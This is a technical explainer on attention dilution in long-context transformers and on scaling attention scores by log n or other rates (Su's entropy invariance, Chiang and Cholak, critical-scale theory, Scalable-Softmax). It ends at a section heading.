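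The same is true in the Gaussian model. If the scores have a standard deviation of 2, about 36% of the tokens hold 95% of the weight at any context length. With a standard deviation of 3, about 9% do. A head can therefore look equally sparse at 10,000 tokens and at a million, even though each token's weight is typically a hundred times smaller in the longer context. To resist dilution, a head must keep its weight on a fixed number of tokens rather than a fixed fraction.

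Skipping the tail doesn't undo dilution either. If the skipped tokens hold 5% of the weight, removing them raises the remaining weights by only about 5%, and the method still keeps the competitors that take substantial weight from the target token. With full attention, Llama-3.1-8B's RULER score fell from 96.2 at 4,000 tokens to 77.0 at 128,000. When the method aimed to keep 95% of the weight, the score fell from 96.1 to 78.3 over the same range.

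### How a sink can hide dilution

A head can look concentrated by every common measure while the weight on its useful tokens shrinks. If a sink gets 60% of a head's weight at every length, and the head spreads the other 40% evenly over the rest of the text, each of the other tokens gets less weight as the text grows.

| Context length | Sink's weight | Weight of each other token | Entropy as a share of its maximum | Effective number, 1 / sum of squares |
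|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.6 | 0.000098 | 0.48 | 2.8 |
| 131,072 | 0.6 | 0.0000031 | 0.46 | 2.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.6 | 0.0000004 | 0.45 | 2.8 |

The effective number stays at 2.8 and the entropy falls slightly relative to its maximum, so neither measure shows flattening. Yet the weight on each token other than the sink falls by a factor of 244 between the first row and the last. Xiao and colleagues' finding that one token often receives over half the weight is therefore compatible with the weight on every other token steadily shrinking.

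The sink doesn't change the ratio between any two other tokens' weights, because that ratio depends only on their scores. If a target is among those tokens, its share of the remaining 40% follows the same formula as in a head without a sink. Researchers could therefore measure dilution of the content by removing the sink and rescaling the other weights to sum to one. In this example, the rescaled weights would be equal at every length.

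### Can training on long texts prevent flattening?

A head can also stay focused because it learned larger margins in training. In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on texts of different lengths and compared their attention at 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. At each length, attention in the models trained on longer texts had lower entropy and more weights close to zero.

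Comparing models at the same length is essential because the study counts weights below a fixed threshold, and this count tends to rise with length even if attention is completely flat. For example, an even spread over 10,000 tokens gives each one a weight of 0.0001, below a threshold of 0.001. At equal lengths, a difference between models must come from their scores.

When the range of scores is fixed, normalising over longer sequences makes attention flatter. Muhtar and colleagues write that it makes attention more peaked, and partly attribute the effect to this. A better explanation is that training on longer texts rewards a model for separating relevant tokens more clearly from the many others.

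To keep the target's weight constant as the context grows from 4,096 to 131,072 tokens, the margin only has to grow by log 32, or about 3.5. Score ranges already differ by more than that between heads of the smaller Gemma model, so this increase seems achievable for at least some heads. The required margin keeps growing beyond the length of the longest training texts, but nothing trains the model to widen its margins further.

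But lower entropy doesn't prove that the relevant tokens gained weight, a caveat that *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* makes about its own entropy measurements. The models trained on longer texts might have learned to pick out relevant tokens more sharply or to put more weight on a sink.

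## Where does the idea of multiplying scores by log n come from?

Where training stops widening the score margins, a formula can take over, with an inverse temperature β that grows with the context length n. This turns a margin of Δ into βΔ, so the target's weight against n − 1 equal competitors becomes

target's weight = 1 / [1 + (n − 1)e^(−βΔ)].

To hold this weight at some value w, β has to satisfy

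βΔ = log(n − 1) + log[w/(1 − w)].

The last term doesn't depend on n, so if Δ is fixed, β must grow like log n. With a margin of Δ = 5, keeping half the weight on the target requires a β of 1.38 at a thousand tokens and 2.76 at a million.

Most proposals drop the constant term and set β = s log n for some constant s. The target's weight is then close to 1/(1 + n^(1 − sΔ)), which stays at one half only if sΔ = 1. If sΔ is 1.2, the weight rises from 0.80 at a thousand tokens to 0.94 at a million. If sΔ is 0.8, it falls from 0.20 to 0.06 over the same range, which is still a far slower decline than without scaling.

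*A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) also shows that log n/Δ is the critical value of β for equal competitors, but that other score distributions require other rates.

Before anyone proposed log n for practical models, theorists had used length-dependent factors to make softmax imitate hard attention, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring token. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (2021) does this with a factor of order n log n. The formula above gives a factor that large if the margin shrinks like 1/n. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version, in which the necessary temperature depends on the gap between the highest score and the rest.

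The log n factor comes from two sources, a series of blog posts by Su Jianlin and a paper by David Chiang and Peter Cholak. Their arguments differ, but the work was not fully independent. Su mentions in his first post that he had come across Chiang and Cholak's paper while reading submissions to a 2022 conference.

### Keeping the entropy constant

Su Jianlin (2021), in *Understanding Attention Scaling from the Perspective of Entropy Invariance*, proposed that a head's attention entropy should hardly change when a few tokens are added to the text, a property he called entropy invariance. He reasoned that the new tokens would otherwise dilute the attention on the existing ones and change the head's output too much. Entropy invariance suits heads that retrieve one fact, but not those that gather information from the whole text.

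Su replaced the usual factor of 1/√d on the dot product with κ log n/d, where κ is a constant. He assumed that queries and keys have length √d and that the keys point in random directions. With a further approximation, he found an entropy of about log n − 0.24λd, where λ is the factor on the dot product. Setting this to zero gives λ = log n/(0.24d).

Su chose κ so that the new formula would match standard attention at 512 tokens, then a common training length, rather than calculating it from the 0.24. For d = 64 this makes κ about 1.3, while the derivation gives 4.2. Only the dependence on log n therefore comes from the derivation, and the overall level comes from existing practice. Su's formula multiplies ordinary scores by β = log n/log 512, which is 1 at 512 tokens and 2.2 at a million.

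He tested the formula on two small RoFormer models that had to fill in masked words. Both trained on texts of 64 tokens.

| Test length | β in the scaled model | Accuracy, standard attention | Accuracy, scaled attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.67 | 43.27% | 43.11% |
| 128 | 0.78 | 36.53% | 41.17% |
| 256 | 0.89 | 23.02% | 34.04% |
| 512 | 1.00 | 15.12% | 20.15% |
| 1,024 | 1.11 | 11.54% | 13.58% |

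Scaling made almost no difference at the training length and added 11 percentage points at four times that length. At 1,024 tokens it added only 2, and both models had lost most of their accuracy. In *The Road to Transformer Upgrade*, a later post on his site kexue.fm, Su writes that when a text exceeds the training length, attention has more tokens to cover and the text includes positions that did not occur in training. The log n factor addresses only the larger number of tokens.

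### The quick derivation, line by line

Su found his first derivation cumbersome and published a shorter one in April 2022, in *A Quick Derivation of Entropy-Invariant Softmax*. It starts with the entropy of softmax weights aᵢ when every score sᵢ is multiplied by β. Substituting the softmax formula into the definition of entropy gives

H = log[exp(βs₁) + … + exp(βsₙ)] − β(a₁s₁ + … + aₙsₙ).

This line is exact. The sum in the square brackets equals n times its average term, so

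H = log n + log[average of exp(βsᵢ)] − β(a₁s₁ + … + aₙsₙ).

This is exact too. Su then makes a mean-field approximation, which replaces the average of the exponentials with the exponential of the average. If s̄ is the plain average of the scores, the middle term becomes βs̄. Next, he assumes that softmax puts nearly all its weight on the highest score, s_max, so the weighted average in the last term becomes s_max. The result is

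H ≈ log n − β(s_max − s̄).

If the gap between the highest and the average score, s_max − s̄, doesn't depend on n, then β has to grow in proportion to log n for β(s_max − s̄) to offset log n. Su leaves this assumption unstated. With Gaussian scores the gap grows with n, which is one source of the rival rates. Strict proportionality also requires the constant entropy H to be zero. Holding H at another value H₀ would give β = (log n − H₀)/(s_max − s̄), which still increases linearly with log n.

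The mean-field approximation is accurate when β is small and the scores barely differ after scaling, while the other approximation is accurate when one token dominates. Both make the estimate too low, the first because the average of the exponentials is never below the exponential of the average, and the second because a weighted average never exceeds the maximum.

The error can be very large. In the earlier example of a million Gaussian scores with a standard deviation of 2, the effective number of tokens was about 135,000. The highest of those scores is typically about 9.7 above the average, so Su's formula gives an entropy of 4.1, or about 60 effective tokens. Su presents the derivation as quick and intuitive, and it is better read as a reason to expect sharpening to help than as a way to calculate how much sharpening a head needs.

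Su's estimate does agree with the constant-weight derivation in the one-target case. There, s_max − s̄ is almost exactly Δ, so the estimate reaches zero when βΔ = log n, which is where the target holds half the weight. The true entropy at that point is 4.1 for a thousand tokens and 7.6 for a million, because the other half of the weight is spread over more tokens. To keep the entropy constant, the target's weight must therefore rise with n. For an entropy of 1, it rises from about 0.90 at a thousand tokens to 0.94 at a million. This adds only a term of order log(log n) to βΔ, so βΔ grows like log n whether the weight or the entropy is held constant.

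Su gives a looser argument in *Entropy-Invariant Attention from the Perspective of the JL Lemma*. It is based on the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a mathematical result that n vectors need only about log n dimensions to stay distinguishable. Ideally, a head's query vectors would therefore have more entries in a longer text, and multiplying the scores by log n compensates for the entries they lack. Su describes this connection as intuitive and qualitative.

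### Is the first symbol a 1?

Chiang and Cholak's *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) started from a limit that Michael Hahn had proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019). Hahn showed that changing one input symbol changes a softmax transformer's final output by at most a constant divided by n, the length of the input. If the right answer depends on a single symbol, the outputs for "yes" and "no" must therefore move closer together as the input grows.

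Chiang and Cholak chose one of the simplest tasks with this property, FIRST, which is to report whether a string of 0s and 1s begins with a 1. They built a transformer by hand to solve it. The head that produces the answer gives the first symbol a score of c and every other token a score of 0. The first symbol's value is +½ if it is a 1 and −½ if it is a 0, and all other values are zero. The head's output is therefore ±½ times the first symbol's attention weight, and a final function converts this output into a probability.

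The output always has the right sign, so this transformer makes no errors at any length. But its confidence falls as the input grows, because the attention weight shrinks. With c = 5, the probability it gives to the right answer is 0.62 for 10 tokens, 0.516 for a thousand and 0.50002 for a million. Its cross-entropy, a measure of error that penalises low confidence in the right answer, therefore approaches 1 bit, the value it would have if the transformer gave both answers equal probability.

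A trained network is unlikely to give every other token a value of exactly zero. Chiang and Cholak therefore analysed a flawed version in which every 1 in the string has value +½ and every other token has value −½. The output is then the attention-weighted average of these values, and its sign is certain to match the first symbol only if that symbol has more than half the total weight. That requires c to exceed log(n − 1). They suggest that training on strings of up to N tokens makes c large enough for those strings but not for longer ones.

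Their experiments support this. They trained transformers on strings of 10, 30, 100 or 300 symbols and tested them on strings of 1,000. None reached perfect accuracy, and the one trained on 10 symbols did little better than guessing. The shorter the training strings, the less attention weight the first symbol got in the test. The flawed model also does poorly on long strings. If c is just above log 9, which is enough for 10 tokens, the first symbol counts as much as 9 others, and the vote is right for only about 61% of random strings of 1,000 symbols.

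Multiplying the scores by log n fixes both versions. With c = 1, the first symbol's scaled score is log n and its exponential is n. The other n − 1 tokens still contribute 1 each, so the first symbol's weight is n/(2n − 1), just over half at every length. A standard head trained on strings of N tokens needs to learn a c of about log N, which is too small for longer strings. With the scaling, the head needs a c of about 1 whatever N is. In the experiments, the scaled transformers solved the 1,000-symbol test perfectly after training at any of the four lengths.

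Chiang and Cholak also prove that a transformer with log n scaling can be built to recognise FIRST at every length with a cross-entropy as close to zero as desired. The first symbol always has more than half the weight, so the hand-built head's output is always more than ¼ from zero. Multiplying that output by 20, for example, gives a cross-entropy of at most 0.01 bits. Without log n scaling, no fixed multiplier would be enough for all lengths.

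The proposition covers only FIRST, and it proves that suitable parameters exist without showing that training will find them. Chiang and Cholak also studied PARITY, the task of deciding whether a string has an odd number of 1s. They built a transformer that solves it, but standard transformers failed to learn it under every training setting they tried. Every symbol matters equally in PARITY, so there is no single symbol for attention to focus on.

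### The translation test

Chiang and Cholak trained English-to-Vietnamese translation models with and without the factor to see whether it helps outside such puzzles. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training and test sentences | Standard attention | Scores multiplied by log n |
|---|---|---|
| All lengths in both | 32.6 | 32.5 |
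| Training up to 20 tokens, test over 20 tokens | 11.4 | 12.4 |

The one-point gain on longer sentences was statistically significant (p < 0.01), and the difference when training and test lengths matched was not. The gain is small compared with the drop from about 32 to 11, but dilution may not explain the rest of that drop. The models trained on short sentences also had a third as much training text and were tested on unfamiliar positions.

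Su objected that a natural logarithm makes the factor too large for long texts, which leaves almost no gradient for training. He also argued that translation sentences, at around 20 tokens, were too short for the problem to appear. The factor is 3.0 at 20 tokens and 6.2 at 512. His concern is reasonable for the start of training, when scores have a standard deviation of about 1. In the Gaussian model, a β of 6.2 at 512 tokens is well above 3.5, the threshold at which a few tokens get most of the weight. Su avoids this by dividing the factor by log 512.

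### A correction for a mismatch in length

In both Su's test and the translation test, scaling helped on texts longer than the training texts and made almost no difference when the lengths matched. If every text has the same length, log n is a constant that training can cancel. At 20 tokens, for example, log n is about 3, and dividing all queries and keys by √3 cancels it. A model without the factor can likewise learn the scale it needs at its training length. Su's scaled model trained with a β of only 0.67 and was as accurate at 64 tokens as the standard model. Su reports that 512 can stay as the base of the logarithm for other training lengths with almost no effect on the results.

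The constant does matter when the factor is added to a finished model, because β must then equal 1 at the training length N. Su's later formula, log n/log N, meets this condition. Keeping a target's weight at its training-length value requires

β = 1 + log(n/N)/Δ,

which matches Su's formula only when Δ = log N, that is, when the target held about half the weight at the training length. Heads with smaller margins need more sharpening. Going from 4,096 to 131,072 tokens with a margin of 5 takes a β of 1.69, while Su's formula gives 1.42.

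*Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) measured the correction on a frozen model with no position encoding and a training length of about 2,000 tokens. The model needed its original scale multiplied by about 1.2 at twice the training length, 1.5 at four times and 1.8 at eight times. Su's formula gives 1.09, 1.18 and 1.27. The need for a larger β on longer texts, with all other parameters fixed, is good evidence of a length mismatch, but the correction was well above log n/log N.

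The same adjustment did not extend the range of a model with RoPE at any scale from 0.8 to 1.4 times the original. Su's small models also used RoPE and did benefit, so position encoding doesn't always prevent a gain. But sharper attention can't make up for positions that a model handles badly.

A fixed increase in β can be right for only one context length. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) tested three versions of a model that combines softmax attention with a kind that needs less compute. The task was to find a fact hidden in a long text. Without scaling, the model did poorly on longer texts. Multiplying all scores by 1.5 helped, and a factor that grew with the logarithm of the token's position worked best.

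## Is the logarithm the right rate?

The log n rate follows from assuming that the target leads its competitors by the same margin at every length. If the margin changes with length, or if competitors have many different scores, the same reasoning can give another rate. Theorists have derived √(log n), log n and a power of n. Hayase and Karakida classify the rate of YaRN, a method for extending a trained model's context window, as (log n)². Between a thousand and a million tokens, √(log n) grows by 41%, log n doubles and (log n)² quadruples.

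### Tokens that are all equally similar

*Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) derives log n from a simplified attention layer with no learned matrices. Each token is a vector of length 1. The score between two tokens is the cosine of the angle between them, and β multiplies this score. In the simplest version, every pair of different tokens has the same cosine ρ, and a token's cosine with itself is 1, so each token's score with itself is 1 − ρ higher than its score with any other token. This is the equal-competitor case, with each token as its own target.

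Suppose β = γ log n for some constant γ. When all competitors have equal scores, the threshold is where γ times the margin equals 1. The margin here is 1 − ρ, so the threshold is γ = 1/(1 − ρ). Below it, a token's weight on itself tends to zero, and every token's output approaches the same average vector. Above it, each token attends only to itself, so the layer returns its input unchanged.

With ρ = 0.5, the threshold is γ = 2. In very long contexts, one layer raises the cosine between two tokens from 0.5 to 1 if γ is below 2, and to 0.8 if γ equals 2. If γ is above 2, the cosine stays at 0.5. A residual connection weakens the effect. If the layer adds back an input vector of length 1, those cosines become 0.8, 0.64 and 0.5 respectively.

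The same threshold affects training. Chen and colleagues prove that the gradient passing through the attention step tends to zero as n grows if the scaling is below the threshold, and that its size doesn't depend on n if the scaling is above it.

In this symmetrical version, attention is useful only exactly at the threshold. With more varied tokens, it can be useful over a range of β. Suppose each token in a context of a million has a thousand close neighbours, with a cosine of 0.8 to each neighbour and 0.2 to everything else, and the number of neighbours grows like √n. The theory then predicts that attention goes mainly to the neighbours for any γ between 0.83 and 2.5. β still grows like log n, but the constant γ can vary threefold.

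The model differs from a retrieval head, which has to attend to a token other than the current one. Chen and colleagues also say their result justifies the scaling in both YaRN and Alibaba's Qwen models, although their own table lists YaRN as (log n)². They attribute the log n rate to the gaps between the top scores in their model, which stay about the same size as the context grows.

### Random scores

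Alessio Giorlandino and Sebastian Goldt dropped that property in *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them* (2026). They modelled the scores of an untrained transformer as correlated Gaussian variables and used a heuristic method from statistical physics to place the transition at a β proportional to √(log n). The threshold for independent Gaussian scores, √(2 log n)/σ, depends on n in the same way.

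Chen and colleagues give a derivation for independent scores with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of n such scores is about √(2 log n). The typical gap between it and the next highest is about 1/√(2 log n), which is 0.27 at a thousand tokens and 0.19 at a million. Softmax separates the two once β times the gap is around 1, which requires a β of about √(2 log n).

As n increases, the gap between the highest score and the average one grows, from about 3.7 at a thousand tokens to 5.3 at a million. β therefore needs to grow less to suppress most of the context, even though the shrinking gap between the top scores might suggest a faster rate than log n.

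In this model, the top token is just the one with the highest of n random scores. Sharpening can give a real target most of the weight only if it outscores all of these random competitors, which takes a score of about 5.3 at a million tokens.

### Equal attention to near and distant text

Anson, Wang and Aitchison (2025), in *Scale-invariant attention*, also arrive at √(log n), but they start from how a head should divide its attention between nearby and distant text. They consider ranges such as 10–100 tokens back, roughly the same paragraph, and 1,000–10,000 tokens back, roughly the same document. They propose two conditions:

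- **Total attention:** each range should get a similar total. Formally, for any whole number k above 1, the expected sum of the exponentiated scores between t and kt tokens back must stay between two positive constants as t grows.
- **Sparsity:** attention should become more selective in more distant ranges. In the strong version, a head that attends to about 8 tokens in the 10–100 range also attends to about 8 in the 1,000–10,000 range, so the entropy within a range stays bounded. In the weak version, the entropy may grow, but more slowly than log t.

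To meet these conditions, Anson and colleagues multiply the score of the token t places back by a factor a and add a bias m:

a² = 1 + 2 log(1 + t/τ)

m = −2 log(1 + t/τ).

The constant τ sets the size of the nearby region where scores stay almost unchanged. Of the five values tried, 10 worked best. If the original scores are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average exponentiated score at distance t from the query is proportional to 1/(1 + t/τ). Far from the query, these averages add up to about the same total over every tenfold range of distance.

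The factor a grows like √(2 log t), where t is the distance to the token, not the context length. With τ = 10, the adjustment multiplies the score of a token 1,000 places back by 3.2 and then subtracts 9.2. That token matches a nearby token with an average score only if its original score is at least 2.9, and about one Gaussian score in 500 is that high. For a token a million places back, the original score must be at least 4.7, and fewer than one in 700,000 are that high. In a context of a million tokens, the latest 100 contribute about a fifth of the expected denominator, compared with 0.01% without the adjustment.

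Anson and colleagues prove the total-attention condition for Gaussian scores, but for sparsity they prove only a related property of the scores before normalisation. In simulations, the entropy within a range grew roughly like √(log t), which satisfies the weak version but not the strong one.

They then trained GPT-2-style models with 162 million parameters on texts of 4,000 tokens. They fine-tuned the models for 300 steps to find numbers hidden in texts of that length, and tested them on texts of up to 64,000 tokens. Some of the models used p-RoPE, a version of RoPE without the slowest rotations. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token.

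| Method | Loss at 4,000 tokens | Loss at 64,000 tokens | Retrieval accuracy at 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 3.261 | 5.260 | 0% |
| p-RoPE | 3.260 | 5.735 | 0% |
| log n scaling with RoPE | 3.260 | 3.378 | 6.4% |
| log n scaling with p-RoPE | 3.256 | 3.317 | 93.9% |
| ALiBi | 3.281 | 3.270 | 0.3% |
| Scale-invariant attention with p-RoPE | 3.244 | 3.247 | 96.9% |

Scale-invariant attention had the lowest loss at both lengths, and it kept its advantage in a model with 304 million parameters. But the scale-invariant model also penalises distance, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using √(log n) instead of log n. ALiBi, which has a distance penalty but no sharpening, had a lower loss at 64,000 tokens than either log n model, so the penalty may account for much of scale-invariant attention's advantage.

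ALiBi almost never found the hidden numbers at 64,000 tokens, so a low loss on long texts doesn't prove that a model can use distant information. Position encoding mattered as much as the choice of rate. With log n scaling, replacing RoPE with p-RoPE raised retrieval accuracy from 6.4% to 93.9%. Anson and colleagues also found that their method did not extend well to long contexts with ordinary RoPE.

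### Counting the close competitors

Hayase and Karakida explain the different rates by counting how many tokens score close to the top. Let N(t) be the number of tokens whose scores lie within t of the highest score, including the top token itself. The critical scale Λ is the largest value that log N(t)/t takes for any positive t:

Λ = sup over t > 0 of log N(t)/t.

Equivalently, Λ is the smallest value for which the number of competitors, N(t), never exceeds e^(Λt). A competitor at gap t has e^(−βt) times the top token's weight. Whether attention concentrates depends on which exponential changes faster as t increases.

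If β is larger than Λ, the weights fall faster than the competitors accumulate. Adding up the competitors' contributions under the limit e^(Λt) shows that the top token gets at least 1 − Λ/β of the weight, which is half when β is 2Λ and 90% when β is 10Λ.

If β is smaller than Λ, the top token's weight is at most e^(−(Λ − β)t*), where t* is the gap at which log N(t)/t reaches its maximum, Λ. This is because e^(Λt*) tokens lie within that gap, and each adds at least e^(−βt*) to the denominator, measured relative to the top token. With a million tokens and all competitors 5 below the top, the top token gets at most 0.1% of the weight if β is half of Λ.

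The theorem covers any set of scores without an exact tie for the highest score. Under it, the entropy tends to zero if β/Λ grows without limit, and the difference between the two largest weights tends to zero if β/Λ shrinks to zero. In the second case, the weights need not vanish, because two nearly tied tokens can each have about half the weight while the others get almost nothing. To prove that every weight vanishes, Hayase and Karakida must also assume that N(t*) grows without limit.

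The value of Λ for a million tokens depends heavily on where the competitors' scores lie.

| Competitors' scores | Λ at 1,000 tokens | Λ at 1,000,000 tokens | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 5 below the top | 1.4 | 2.8 | log n |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | about 3.7 | about 5.3 | √(log n) |
| All below the top by a gap that shrinks from 5 to 2.5 | 1.4 | 5.5 | (log n)² |
| 100 of them 1 below the top, the rest 5 below | 4.6 | 4.6 | none up to about 10¹⁰ tokens |

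For equal competitors, N(t) jumps from 1 to n at t = 5, so Λ is log(1,000,000)/5, or 2.8. This is also the β at which the target gets half the weight.

For Gaussian scores, the number N(t) of tokens within t of the top score is roughly e^(mt − t²/2), where m = √(2 log n) is the approximate top score. So log N(t)/t is about m − t/2, which rises toward m as t shrinks. At a million tokens, m is about 5.3. The gaps at the top are random in any one text, so Λ is random too, and 5.3 is only its typical size.

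The last row shows that β doesn't always have to grow with the context. The critical scale can stay fixed if the number of close competitors does, but Λ rises if longer texts bring more close competitors or bring them closer to the top.

This also explains why Su's principle of entropy invariance doesn't determine a rate without an assumption about the scores. His quick derivation gives log n because it assumes a fixed gap between the highest and the average score. With Gaussian scores that gap grows like √(2 log n), and the same derivation gives β = √(log n/2), or 2.6 at a million tokens. The more accurate entropy formula for Gaussian scores doubles this to √(2 log n), or 5.3.

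### What rate do trained models prefer?

Hayase and Karakida ran two experiments, which gave very different exponents. They multiplied the attention scores of Qwen-7B-Chat, which has a training length of 8,192 tokens, by (log n/log 8,192)^ξ on longer texts. Setting ξ = 1 gives Su's formula, which is Qwen's default. Perplexity on both books and research papers was lowest at ξ = 2.5 for texts of 16,384 tokens and at ξ = 2.0 for texts of 32,768.

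At the end of a 16,384-token text, an exponent of 2.5 multiplies the scores by 1.20, compared with 1.08 for Su's formula. At 32,768 tokens, an exponent of 2 gives 1.33, compared with 1.15. The previous section's model without position encoding also needed more sharpening than Su's formula provides.

In the other experiment, Hayase and Karakida repeated a test that Nakanishi had used to motivate Scalable-Softmax. They trained GPT models with 124 million parameters from scratch on texts of 1,024 tokens, with a separate learned β for every context length. They then fitted these values to a constant times (log n)^ξ, leaving out lengths below 64. The best-fitting exponents were 0.40 to 0.50 on two sets of web text. With exponents in this range, β grows by 23% to 29% between 64 and 1,024 tokens, compared with 67% if it were proportional to log n.

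Hayase and Karakida tested whether the scores predicted these results by calculating Λ for individual queries and estimating its growth exponent. The table uses the GPT models at the end of training. The preferred exponents here come from a fit at six context lengths, so they differ slightly from the range above.

| Model and text | Preferred exponent for β | Exponent estimated from Λ |
|---|---|---|
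| Qwen, books, up to 16,384 tokens | 2.5 | 2.31 |
| Qwen, books, up to 32,768 tokens | 2.0 | 1.76 |
| Qwen, research papers, up to 16,384 tokens | 2.5 | 2.33 |
| Qwen, research papers, up to 32,768 tokens | 2.0 | 1.74 |
| GPT, SlimPajama | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| GPT, OpenWebText | 0.42 | 0.69 |

The estimates from the scores are above 1 for Qwen and below 1 for GPT, which agrees with the preferred exponents. In Qwen, the gap t* at which competition is strongest shrank quickly as the context grew, so β had to grow quickly for softmax to separate the top tokens. In GPT, the gap shrank more slowly than the ratio of log N to log n, where N is the number of tokens within the gap, so a slower increase in β was enough.

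The experiments also differed in what could adapt to longer contexts. Qwen was already trained and was run beyond its training length, so only β could adapt to the longer texts, apart from a standard adjustment to the position encoding. The GPT models stayed within their training length, and training could adjust their queries and keys along with β. In the GPT models, some of the sharpening that long contexts need may therefore have come from larger score margins.

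Neither experiment establishes a power of log n. The β that keeps a target's weight at its training-length value increases linearly with log n. This β matches Qwen's preferred factors of 1.20 and 1.33 if the margins are 3.4 and 4.2, which are plausible for trained heads. Qwen's results are compatible with both a log n law that has a constant term and an exponent near 2. The preferred exponent also fell from 2.5 to 2.0 as the text doubled in length, which suggests that a single power doesn't describe the data well.

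The GPT result also depends on a constant term. Each head multiplied the shared β by its own learned scale and added its own learned constant, so the exponents of 0.40 to 0.50 describe only the shared part. When Hayase and Karakida allowed another constant in the fit, the best-fitting exponent varied between training snapshots and equalled 1 in only 3 of 28 snapshots. Starting the fit at 200 tokens instead of 64 also raised the exponent, from 0.38 to 0.48 on one dataset and from 0.47 to 0.62 on the other. They trained each configuration only once, so variation between training runs is unknown.

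The evidence that Λ marks a transition is stronger. Across about 45,000 sets of Qwen scores, the top token's median weight was 0.15–0.20 when β was half of Λ, 0.40–0.45 when β equalled Λ, and 0.62–0.64 when β was 1.5 times Λ. The change is gradual, but it happens around β = Λ, as predicted.

But Λ often depends on only a few tokens. In an example that Hayase and Karakida chose as representative of Qwen at 32,768 tokens, Λ was 4.2 because about four tokens scored within 0.33 of the top. The factor that worked best at this length was 1.33, less than a third of Λ. The model evidently predicted text best with attention well below the point where one token dominates, perhaps because many heads need to combine information from several tokens. So the theory may help predict how fast β should grow, but it doesn't give the value of β at which a head works best.

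These results are evidence against a universal exponent. A rule that works for one model within its training length can be too weak for another model running beyond its training length, and heads in the same model can have different values of Λ. Choosing a rate therefore requires measuring the model's scores at the lengths where it will run.

### How the weights behave at the critical rate

The four researchers who proved the log n phase transition later derived a power of n from a different arrangement of tokens. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (Bruno, Chen and colleagues, 2026) fixes one query and places n keys at random on a sphere in d dimensions. The score is again the cosine between query and key, multiplied by β.

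Softmax gives comparable weights to keys whose cosines differ by no more than about 1/β. Near the query, such keys lie in a patch of the sphere whose radius is proportional to 1/√β. The sphere's surface has d − 1 dimensions, so the expected number of keys in the patch is proportional to n/β^((d − 1)/2). This number stays near one when β grows like n^(2/(d − 1)), which is the critical rate.

Bruno and colleagues prove what happens to the largest weights as n grows:

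- If β grows more slowly than the critical rate, every individual weight tends to zero.
- If β grows at the critical rate, a few of the closest keys keep a substantial share of the weight. Their shares remain random however long the context is, because they depend on where the closest keys happen to lie.
- If β grows faster than the critical rate, the closest key gets all the weight.

A β that keeps attention selective therefore doesn't guarantee the top token any particular weight. Two texts of the same length can give very different top weights even if their keys come from the same distribution.

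Small individual weights can still produce a precise output. In three dimensions, with 10,000 keys and a β of 100, about 50 keys lie in the patch around the query, and the top 50 hold about 63% of the weight. Each has little weight, but all 50 point in nearly the same direction. Bruno and colleagues prove that, as long as β keeps growing, the head's output approaches the value vector of a key that matches the query exactly, even when β grows too slowly for any individual key to keep its weight.

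The exponent is small in high dimensions, so a power of n can grow more slowly than log n over a wide range of context lengths. For keys with 64 entries the exponent is 2/63, and β would rise by only 25% between a thousand and a million tokens, which is less than under √(log n). But the formula is a poor guide at those lengths, because its derivation assumes that the closest keys point almost exactly along the query. The closest of a million random keys with 64 entries is typically still about 57 degrees away from the query.

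Real keys are unlikely to be spread evenly in all directions. If they lie on a smooth, lower-dimensional surface that passes through the query's direction, the surface's dimension determines how fast β grows. With ten dimensions, β grows like n^0.2, so it quadruples between a thousand and a million tokens. Bruno and colleagues, like Hayase and Karakida, conclude that the competing laws reflect different arrangements of scores and don't contradict one another. Neither theory predicts which arrangement a trained head will have, and Hayase and Karakida say that deriving it from a model's architecture, data and training is an open problem.

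## Does Scalable-Softmax work, and should every head be sharpened alike?

Scalable-Softmax (SSMax) fixes the rate of sharpening at log n and leaves its strength to training. Nakanishi proposed it as a replacement for softmax in attention layers. It multiplies a head's scores by β = s log n, where each head learns its own s. If zᵢ is the score of token i, the token's weight is

aᵢ = n^(s·zᵢ) / [n^(s·z₁) + … + n^(s·zₙ)].

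Scalable-Softmax (SSMax) is the softmax formula with n^s in place of e. It adds one parameter, s, per head, so a model with 12 layers of 12 heads needs only 144 extra parameters. Existing attention code can run SSMax by first multiplying each query by s log n.

### A threshold that stays put

Multiplying the scores by s log n gives a target a weight of about 1/(1 + n^(1 − sΔ)) when every other token's score is lower by Δ. The threshold is Δ = 1/s at every context length n. As n grows, the weight approaches one if Δ is above the threshold and zero if it is below.

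Nakanishi illustrates SSMax with s = 0.43, which puts the threshold for the score margin at about 2.3. A token that outscores the rest by 5 then keeps most of the attention at any context length, while one that leads by only 2 eventually loses it as the context grows.

| Context length | β | Margin 5, softmax | Margin 5, SSMax | Margin 2, softmax | Margin 2, SSMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
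| 1,000 | 2.97 | 0.13 | 0.9996 | 0.007 | 0.28 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.94 | 0.00015 | above 0.9999 | 0.000007 | 0.13 |

With four tokens, SSMax is flatter than softmax, because s log n is below 1 until the context reaches about 10 tokens. The target with a margin of 2 loses weight slowly under SSMax and would still have about 5% of the attention in a context of a billion tokens.

When competitors have unequal scores, Nakanishi proves that the top token's weight approaches one as the context grows if it leads the second-highest score by more than 1/s, and tends to zero if every other score is less than 1/s below it. Many heads will fall between these two conditions. Suppose 1/s is 2.3, 100 competitors score 1 below the target, and the rest score 5 below. The target leads the runner-up by less than 1/s, yet its weight rises from 0.16 at a thousand tokens to 0.79 at a million, because β doubles while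 the number of close competitors stays at 100.

### Letting a model choose the rate

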